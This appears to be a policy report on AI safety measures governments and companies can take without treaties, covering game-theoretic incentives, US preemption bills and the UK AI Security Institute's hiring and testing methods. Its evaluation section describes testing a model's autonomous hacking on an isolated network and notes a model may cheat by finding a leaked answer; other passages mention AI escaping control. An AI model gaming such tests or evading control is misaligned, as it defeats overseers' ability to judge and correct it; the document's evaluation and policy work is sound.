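# Early measures for beneficial AI that need no international agreement, and what they pay for

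## What can be started without an international agreement

Governments, companies and charitable foundations can work to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer and more useful to the public without an international agreement. They can pay for research, set up institutes that test AI models, write technical standards, make companies report on their safety practices, or buy computing power for university researchers. Most of these steps concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mainly in the United States and China. People worry that such models could, for example, help criminals attack computer networks or make biological weapons, or escape human control.

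A unilateral measure is a step that one government or organisation can take without any other agreeing to act. A small-group measure takes a few parties, such as several companies, funders or allied states, and stops short of a treaty. One can grow into the other. In October 2022 the United States began on its own to block China's access to advanced chips, and the textbook chapter *International Governance* describes how the Netherlands and Japan, which control key points in the supply chain, came to help enforce the controls. (Their main purpose seems to be military and economic advantage, with AI safety a minor matter at most.)

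Treaty-level measures, such as a shared halt or a global licensing regime, need the main AI powers to take part. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A global licensing regime would bar anyone from training a frontier model without permission, under rules that all the powers accept. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a version modelled on nuclear control. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and a separate agreement would stop countries without a certificate from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield expected such institutions to take "years or decades"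 to build.

### Why treaties between AI powers are slow

American and Chinese leaders both treat AI as a source of military and economic strength, so any proposed limit raises the question of which country would lose more. A three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for further talks in November, but no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and the United States was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the time.

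Checking compliance is hard too. States may refuse to limit themselves unless they can see that others are doing the same, because a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on ends up at a disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, makes this point and adds that researchers have yet to examine many of the practical questions in detail. Belfield describes one proposal, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Some such methods need a long sequence of development steps, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges an early start on them.

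Belfield is more hopeful than most about inspection. Inspectors would have few places to watch, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the argument depends on the best models continuing to need enormous computing power, and Belfield concedes that much better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

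Even if inspectors could verify a treaty, a country that stayed out would take the lead while the others halted. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this objection to the October 2025 call, arguing that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A single government could start funding that work now, whatever it thinks of a treaty that might later use them.

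### A test for starting alone

The measures that can start without an international agreement are those whose benefits to the actor outweigh their drawbacks even if nobody else joins. For a government, the benefits are mostly safety and prosperity at home. For a company, they are profit and reputation, and for a foundation, they are progress on its mission.

The figures in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the test works.

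| Measure | Cost | Return if done alone | Return if all join | Net result alone | Net result if all join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | 1 | 3 | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| Domestic safety rules | 4 | 3 | 8 | −1 | +4 |
| Halt in development | 10 | 2 | 30 | −8 | +20 |

The institute is worth starting alone. It costs 1 and returns 3 at home whatever other countries do, because a government that knows what a model can do is better placed to defend its networks and decide what its agencies should use. A country that halts alone loses 10 in growth and influence and gains only 2, since its rivals go on building the systems it feared. If every country halts, it gains 30 for the same loss. This difference is the case for a treaty and the reason no country wants to halt first.

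The table doesn't show what a country gets if it carries on while everyone else halts. If it gets 25, staying out beats joining, which nets 20, so each country is tempted to cheat even though all would be better off halting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If it gets only 5, because one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, then joining is the best reply to others who join. Each country will then halt if it trusts the rest to do the same. This is called a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone.

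*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) works through small games in which two players each decide whether to start AI on improving itself. When the risks from the two players add up, a risk parameter of 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while at 1/4 going ahead is simply beneficial. When the risks do not add up, a value of 3/2 produces a stag hunt. The paper suggests that the right model probably lies somewhere in between. The difference matters because a prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties, whereas in a stag hunt good evidence of what the others are doing may be enough.

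The test also depends on how dangerous the actor believes the technology to be. Anyone who puts the return from a lone halt at 12, where the table has 2, will think that a country should stop by itself. Roussel and colleagues formalize this idea in a model of two rival states, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state has two thresholds for how bad it considers losing control of the AI. Above one, it halts if its rival halts; above the other, it halts even if its rival races. They judge that the room for a stable halt currently appears limited but is growing as the perceived danger rises. The 15 per cent figure is their own reading of AI researcher surveys, whose results vary widely.

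Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two competing firms, and think that it might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. Once the leading firm's models outrun safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Staying level with safety research is worth at least as much to the pair as racing when

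λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here λ is the rate of disaster from racing, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both go at full speed. The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up through restraint. If, to use invented figures again, racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the firms give up 5 points of growth through restraint. Restraint is then better for the two firms together once racing carries a yearly disaster risk of about 5 per cent. A race can persist above that level of risk, because each firm may race if it expects the other to. Racing stops being a stable outcome only when the risk is high.

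Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm can hide what its internal models can do until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Testing that reveals these capabilities to outsiders early could therefore be useful for a later agreement as well as for the government that pays for the testing.

Passing the test gives an actor a reason to begin a measure, but it does not make the measure sufficient. *International Governance* argues that domestic regulation of AI is not enough, because no country has a monopoly on development and a dangerous model built under lax rules abroad can do harm everywhere. For example, a testing institute in London can easily pass the test and still have no say over a laboratory that never shows it anything.

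### Measures that fall in between

Domestic safety rules are the hardest measure in the table to justify adopting alone. They slow companies down and cost money, and part of the benefit goes to other countries that contributed nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same free-riding among companies: each gains when its competitors invest in security, and each would rather let them do the investing. With the invented figures, a country loses 1 if it adopts the rules alone and gains 4 if every country adopts them.

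The chance that others will follow can make the rules worth adopting. Let *p* be the probability that they adopt the rules because this country did. The expected return is then 3 + 5*p*, which exceeds the cost of 4 once *p* is above 20 per cent. The same calculation for the halt gives a threshold of about 29 per cent, which does not look much higher. But if others do not follow, the country loses 1 under the rules and 8 under the halt. With a halt, it would also need to find out whether its rivals had really stopped.

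One jurisdiction's rules may spread to others. Companies that want to sell in the European Union often find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to build two versions of a product, and other governments sometimes copy EU laws. Legal scholars call this the Brussels Effect, and *International Governance* predicts that it will apply to the EU's AI Act. The chapter illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical American firm that has a facial recognition system, so the example doesn't show that frontier developers behave this way.

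Companies also pay for some safety out of self-interest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that rents out an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agencies lose reputation or pay penalties, so they are willing to make the model safer themselves or pay the provider to do it. This incentive is limited to accidents whose losses fall on a company. In the model, the provider bears none of the agencies' losses directly, and a catastrophe that fell on the general public would give the agencies little more reason to act.

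Standards are easier to start without an international agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but it treats standard-setting as a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Companies may still disagree about whose method to adopt, but once most of them measure something the same way, few gain by measuring it differently.

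### How a measure starts

A measure that passes the test still needs someone with the authority to start it. There are six common ways to start one, and they differ a good deal in how easily a successor can undo them.

- A budget line: a legislature or ministry gives a body money each year, and can cut it the next.
- An executive decision. This is quick, and just as quick to reverse. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies that build powerful models to share safety details with the government; *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses Trump's repeal of it as an example of oversight that vanished with a change of president.
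- A state law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the company had supported SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These are transparency requirements, legal duties on a company to publish information about its models or safety practices. Amodei now wants binding tests as well.
- A grant, from a foundation or a public research agency, which needs only a funder and somebody able to do the work.
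- A company policy, such as a promise of pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its public release.
- A contract condition. A ministry, bank or hospital that buys an AI system can refuse to sign until the seller hands over test results.

Several companies can also adopt a policy together, as a small-group measure. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

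Four bodies already do much of the work that these routes make possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department that was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. METR, an American nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews companies' claims about risk.

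### What the money buys

Most of this spending goes on public-interest technical capacity, meaning the staff, tools, computing and access that let people outside AI companies understand, test and improve AI systems. Staff are the first priority because little else is useful without them. An institute needs engineers who could work at a frontier company, and biologists and security specialists who can judge whether an AI system's answer is dangerous or only sounds alarming.

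Their main product is evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. People have to write the tasks, build simulated computer networks for testing a model's hacking ability, and replace both when they become too easy for the models. Running the tests takes computing power, as does research on the models.

Access is harder to buy. Testers may need versions of a model without its safeguards, or even its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whatever the testers' budget, the company decides whether to hand these over unless a law or contract obliges it to. Money can pay for security that makes a company less reluctant, since an institute that holds unreleased models is a target for the same thieves as the company that made them. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and reported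 in 2024 that no AI company met even the third level, at which a developer could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

### Where the views part

People who accept that some measures can start now still disagree about which should come first. Some want governments to hire experts before they write rules, because expertise takes years to build. Others would rely on private evaluators and auditors, or on standards and agreements that companies make among themselves. A separate proposal is to spend public money on safety research, defensive technology and shared computing. Opponents of regulation think much of this goes too far and will mostly protect the leading companies, while supporters of a halt think it falls far short and that binding limits have to come first.

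Much of the disagreement is about factual questions: whether a testing body can do its job without legal power, whether tests and grants make a disaster less likely, and whether a country that acts alone leads others to follow or gives them a reason to wait.

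## The case for building government capacity before writing rules

Before a government regulates AI, it can prepare to regulate it well. Winter and Bullock (2026) make a detailed case for doing this first in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on information, expertise and legal powers they could use later. Most of these measures pass the test for starting alone.

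### From uncertainty to preparation

The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Winter and Bullock use the term for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
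3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will sooner or later need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption counts against detailed rules today, because legislators who guess wrong about a technology write laws that miss it. Winter and Bullock's example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The third and fourth count against doing nothing. On this reasoning, a government should build what would be useful in almost any future, such as a staff that understands the models and a steady supply of information about them. (This puts Winter and Bullock between advocates of permissionless innovation, who would leave AI mostly to existing laws, and followers of the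 precautionary principle, who would hold systems back until developers show that they are safe.)

Some invented figures show how much the case depends on the fourth assumption. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a competent institution takes four years to build. A government that starts today has a 40 per cent chance of being too late, and one that waits three years has a 70 per cent chance.

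By the same figures, in 40 per cent of cases the systems arrive while the government is still hiring, and a crude rule might then have served it better than a half-built institution. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't explain how officials would recognise that point soon enough to act, and Bullock concedes in a shorter restatement of the argument (2026) that people will disagree about when it has come.

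### Whether a 95 per cent chance of waste is acceptable

The strategy is radical in how much its authors would commit to it. They argue that if the stakes are as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing. A pre-publication copy of the essay called for "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". Clark, in *Import AI 456*, quotes the published version, which has the milder "extraordinary" amount. The earlier copy also argues that a policy with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would still be justified "a thousand times over in expectation", because it has a 5 per cent chance of doing some good.

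That depends on how much good and how much harm the policy could do. Let *C* be its cost, *B* the benefit if it works, and *H* the harm if it fails, for example by tying up engineers in useless paperwork. The policy is worth adopting when

0.05*B* > *C* + 0.95*H*

or, multiplying by 20, when *B* is greater than 20*C* + 19*H*.

Suppose a policy costs $100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of working. If failure does no harm, the policy breaks even when success is worth $2 billion. That is 0.002 per cent of the total if $100 trillion is at stake in the transition (another invented figure). For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth $2 trillion, or 2 per cent of the total, which is a lot to expect of a reporting rule. The essay's argument requires only "some positive impact" in the 5 per cent of cases where the policy works, and that could fall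 well short of either figure.

The harm a measure does if it fails matters about as much as its cost. If failure costs the industry $500 million, the break-even benefit rises from $2 billion to $11.5 billion. If failure could do as much damage as success does good, a 5 per cent chance of success is far too low to justify the measure. Winter and Bullock accept this. They warn against counterproductive measures, and they treat costs to innovation as the only ones large enough to matter. Their argument therefore covers only measures that are close to harmless.

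Besides money, governments are limited by how many laws they can pass and how many skilled engineers they can hire. By Winter and Bullock's count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and few engineers can test a frontier model. A bill or a team wasted on one measure is not available for another. The 95 per cent argument can justify a bigger budget, but it doesn't help much in choosing what to do first, because it supports nearly every harmless measure.

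### What companies disclose, and to whom

Winter and Bullock put information near the top of their list. An agency that learns to collect and protect it now should make fewer mistakes with it in an emergency.

When a transparency requirement makes a company publish information, academics, civil society groups and independent researchers can all study it, which gives the government a good deal of free analysis. Competitors and foreign governments can read it too, so a law can't reasonably require companies to disclose trade secrets or security details.

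California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act work mainly in this way. They require frontier developers to publish a safety protocol or an equivalent document. Leading companies already did so voluntarily, so the main immediate gain is that they can no longer quietly stop. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks considerably more of the companies that follow it. They write a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies, and in some cases they must send these to the European AI Office.

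A reporting requirement, by contrast, sends information to a government office in confidence. That information can be too sensitive to publish, so the office has to keep it secure. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the means to do that, and would leave reporting to the federal government.

Under President Biden, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule. It would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report the results of their internal safety tests and the measures protecting their model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency of the reports, but according to Winter and Bullock, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the proposal's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers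 over industry. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Winter and Bullock estimate the total burden at one email every few months from each of about five companies. That estimate covers sending the report but not writing it, although a company that already tests its models would have most of the material. Once both kinds of requirement are in place, they would add auditors to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

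### Whistleblowers and secure sharing

Employees may know of dangers that never reach an official report. California law already protects employees who report a breach of any law or regulation. SB 53 also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Neither protection covers an engineer elsewhere in the company who sees the same danger but no breach of the law.

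That gap can be wide with a new technology. Winter and Bullock mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model to everyone without warning could have done serious damage and would probably have been legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would forbid retaliation against people who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It had not become law when the essay appeared in April 2026. A much broader draft that two members of Congress released in June also includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). EU whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026,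 but generally not dangers that break no EU rule. Such laws cost companies little, though former employees may bring weak lawsuits, and a law drafted too broadly could help someone leave with trade secrets.

Information also has to reach the officials who can use it. Suppose the Commerce Department learns that a model can help design a dangerous virus. Health and defence officials will need the details within hours, over a channel that they are all cleared to use and that was set up before the emergency. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the June draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. Winter and Bullock also want close allies to share test results, as AISI does with its American counterpart, and want the government to clarify that companies can exchange some safety information without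 breaking antitrust law.

Theft can also limit a government's options, because delaying a model's release no longer keeps its capabilities from another state once that state has stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, with compliance as a condition of federal grants and contracts. But they rank hiring above every other measure, and they would establish the US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in law. A House committee backed that step in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

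### Definitions that can change

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and early definitions go out of date quickly. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, and the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was among the best of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold. A regulator with the power to define "frontier model" could have lowered it much sooner.

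Winter and Bullock's conclusion that DeepSeek would have made the threshold more or less obsolete is a bit strong. The $6 million figure excludes the experiments and salaries behind the final run, and a $100 million threshold would still have covered the most expensive models. But it would not have covered cheaper models of similar ability, which become more common as training costs fall.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 included a definition that regulators could update more easily. Legislators probably added the fixed $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the law would not cover them, since a regulator able to lower the threshold at short notice could unexpectedly bring a small company under the law.

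The EU AI Act gives the European AI Office wide discretion over which models count as posing "systemic risk", but it rigidly attaches the duties to models rather than to companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one that carries its own full set of duties.

Legislators can also write an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a law could require stronger security once tests show that a model can break into a well-defended network without help. This would partly settle when to stop preparing, as long as legislators can name the right condition in advance.

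### Federal override of state laws

In the United States, Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Winter and Bullock think the federal government should eventually be the main regulator of frontier AI, but they object to preempting state laws before Congress has decided what will replace them.

Winter and Bullock's example is a moratorium that the House and Senate considered in 2025. The original version would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI. The last version would have lasted five years, exempted some general laws, and applied only to states that took certain federal broadband money. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have reversed the moratorium or followed it with federal rules. Leaving states free to regulate is easier to undo, since Congress can override a particular state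 law once it proves burdensome.

But if Congress is too slow to repair a bad override of state laws, it may also be too slow to remove a bad state law. Winter and Bullock admit that their step-by-step approach will be hard to carry out, but they reply that Congress usually overrides state laws in the same bill that sets a federal rule, so it could replace state transparency requirements with federal ones in a single vote.

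They also described the burden of conflicting state laws on frontier development as almost purely hypothetical in April 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued in December that conflicts already exist. Schruers pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns online safety and offers little evidence about whether SB 53 and RAISE conflict.

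### Where the federal bills stand

Congress and the White House have tried several times to settle the matter:

- In the summer of 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, failed that December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).
- Trump then issued an executive order calling for a national AI policy. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan deal in Congress all the same.
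- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework by the end of the year. It would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new rulemaking agency, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported.
- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft for public comment. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's lawyers thought it could reach three state laws on frontier developers. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
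- On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill developed from it, the FRONTIER Act, and the House referred it to two committees.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The largest would also undergo regular checks by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. Winter and Bullock recommend a similar exchange, in which a federal rule replaces state rules on the same subject.

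The FRONTIER Act only partly follows the advice to keep definitions flexible. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Raising them would keep smaller companies exempt as the industry grows. Covering a cheap and powerful model such as R1 would require lowering them, which the summary doesn't mention.

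In August, one of the bill's sponsors was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

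At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal law. At the panel that Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked the proposed three-year override, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let the states keep handling fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A time limit does address one of Winter and Bullock's worries, since the states would regain their powers without another act of Congress.

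Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take the majority (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Many members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but the president prefers light regulation and may veto a bill (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Sponsors who want a law in 2027 will therefore probably need to offer the White House something it wants, and a uniform national standard is the obvious candidate.

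### Tools that a government might misuse

Libertarian critics worry that officials with new tools will use them too soon, or on problems they only imagine. Winter and Bullock can't rule this out, but they think keeping regulators ignorant is a poor safeguard, because an unprepared government facing sudden public demand for action may write worse and harsher rules than a prepared one. They also point out that most of their measures, such as hiring and testing, give officials no power to stop a company from doing anything.

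Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports all the essay's recommendations, is less sure about that last point. A determined government can often use a power more forcefully than its drafters intended. A duty to report test results is harmless if officials only read the reports, but they could demand ever more detail from a company that has displeased them.

Flexible rules also weaken democratic control. An agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can, partly because fewer people have a say. Some proposals would let agencies skip public comment on draft rules. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much rulemaking Congress can hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock would narrow what agencies may decide and have elected officials oversee them. They add that poor preparation could lead to something much less democratic, such as a rushed, secret government project to build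 the technology.

Deliberate abuse is harder to guard against. Winter and Bullock cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. White House oversight, one of their safeguards against overzealous agencies, is of little use when the White House is behind the abuse. Because of this risk, they suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list of measures.

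The FRONTIER Act includes such a power. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A government might badly need that power one day, but it does not meet the condition behind the 95 per cent argument, because an order based on a false alarm or given for political reasons could do great harm. Congress would need a better reason to grant it than the small chance that it will prove useful.

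## National testing institutes and what their budgets buy

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, hiring experts first and leaving binding law for later. Winter and Bullock published their case for this order more than two years afterward.

AISI is a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers can create a directorate without passing a law, and DSIT already had lawyers, a payroll and a research budget, so the institute could start quickly. A later minister could change or abolish the institute almost as easily. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and added a team on criminal misuse, and neither needed a vote in Parliament.

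### Hiring people the civil service struggles to attract

A division of a ministry has to hire under civil service rules. By law, British civil servants normally get their jobs by winning a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, allows exceptions for limited periods. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

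AISI has relied on these exceptions. According to DSIT's *Response* to a question about such appointments, many recent appointees were technical staff hired for the institute on short terms, with skills the civil service lacked. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing with a temporary appointment of 24 months.

The speed and manner of recruitment matter as well as the length of the contract. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the Commission in 2024 wanting to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who had firm expectations about how employers recruit them. Someone with an offer from a frontier company may not wait months for a selection panel.

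The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert listed a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 in 2026. The institute's *Director AISI* advert listed £100,000 to £162,500, so the director will earn at least £67,500 less than the chief research officer. The *Strategy Lead* advert, for an ordinary policy job at the institute, listed £54,415 plus a pension contribution of £15,764.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports having more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that salaries are still below those in the private sector, but judge that AISI has been effective at bringing technical talent into government. AISI can offer staff early access to the models of several competing developers, which a single company can't.

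Short contracts also mean that institutes regularly lose the people who know how the tests work. If every technical job lasted two years, an institute with 100 technical staff would have to replace 50 of them a year.

### How models reach the institute

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with developers, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and on their continued goodwill. In September 2026, a White House request to the companies interrupted AISI's early access for 17 days. Developers have some reasons to cooperate, since specialists examine their models for free and they may be able to fix a weakness before the public finds it.

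The institute can test open-weight models without any agreement, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It has tested several, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only after they were publicly available.

The AI Security Institute concentrates on dangers related to security. Its *Talent Partner* (2025) job advert lists AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, crimes such as fraud, and loss of control, which means an AI system acting beyond what people can direct or stop. Staff also test companies' safeguards, research how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend (alignment), and have run large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people.

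### One evaluation, from arrival to report

This example is invented, but the order of the work is typical. A company offers the institute a new model three weeks before release, and the institute wants to know whether the model can break into a firm's computer network without human help.

The institute's lawyers and security staff first agree with the developer on who may use the model, where the institute will keep the results, and who will see them. The developer then opens a private connection to the model, which keeps running on the developer's own machines. An engineer checks that the connection can carry thousands of requests a day and finds out exactly which version the institute will be testing, because the results may not apply to a different version released later.

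The practice network has to be ready in advance, because a security specialist may need months to build one. It consists of virtual computers arranged like those of a small firm, with staff laptops, a mail server, and a database that contains a secret string of characters. The model succeeds if it retrieves the string, which a program can check. Engineers cut the network off from the internet so that the model can't attack anyone outside it.

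A language model on its own only produces text, so researchers connect it to a program, often called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a spending limit. Because a poor scaffold can make a strong model look harmless, the researchers spend several days trying other instructions, better tools and higher limits. Even then, they don't know exactly how much more the model could do with another week of work.

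Researchers run each test many times, because the same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability that it fails 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. So 20 straight failures are still compatible with a model that succeeds one time in seven, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying. To rule out success rates above about 3 per cent with the same confidence, the researchers need about 100 failures in a row. If one attempt costs $50 in computing, testing this single task then costs $5,000 instead of $1,000.

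Someone also has to read the records of what the model did. It may have failed because it refused to attack, because the scaffold crashed, or because it lacked the skill, and only the last of these is reassuring. It may also have succeeded by cheating, for example by finding a copy of the answer that an engineer left in the wrong folder. Other AI models can pick out the odd records from thousands, but a security specialist has to decide what they mean.

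Finally, the researchers write up the results alongside those of earlier models on the same tasks. The developer checks the draft for errors and trade secrets. Ministers and security officials get the full version, and the public gets a shorter one without the details that would help an attacker.

An evaluation like this could take three technical people three weeks, not counting the people who built the network. AISI was recruiting for most of these jobs within months of its founding. A January 2024 notice on Wired-Gov listed openings for research engineers to develop testing tools, research scientists to lead projects for the evaluation suite, software engineers, and a chief information security officer.

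### Why biology costs more

Nobody can safely test a model by letting it try to make a dangerous virus. Biologists can instead write difficult questions and grade the model's answers, which is fairly cheap. But a good written answer doesn't show that a beginner could use it in a laboratory, and testing that requires an experiment with people. Volunteers attempt a harmless procedure that calls for similar skills, half with the model's help and half with only the internet.

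The number of volunteers drives the cost. For the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. If the model raises success from 20 to 40 per cent, each group needs about 80 people. At an assumed $5,000 per volunteer for pay, training and materials, plus $200,000 for the laboratory and its supervisors, the study costs $1 million. If the model raises success only from 20 to 30 per cent, each group needs about 290 people and the cost rises to about $3.1 million. A testing institute on a small budget will therefore tend to miss moderate effects, even if its staff do everything right.

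### Inspect, the shared software

Every new institute needs software to send tasks to a model, run the scaffold and record the results. AISI wrote its own, called Inspect, and made it open source, so anyone can use or change it for free.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

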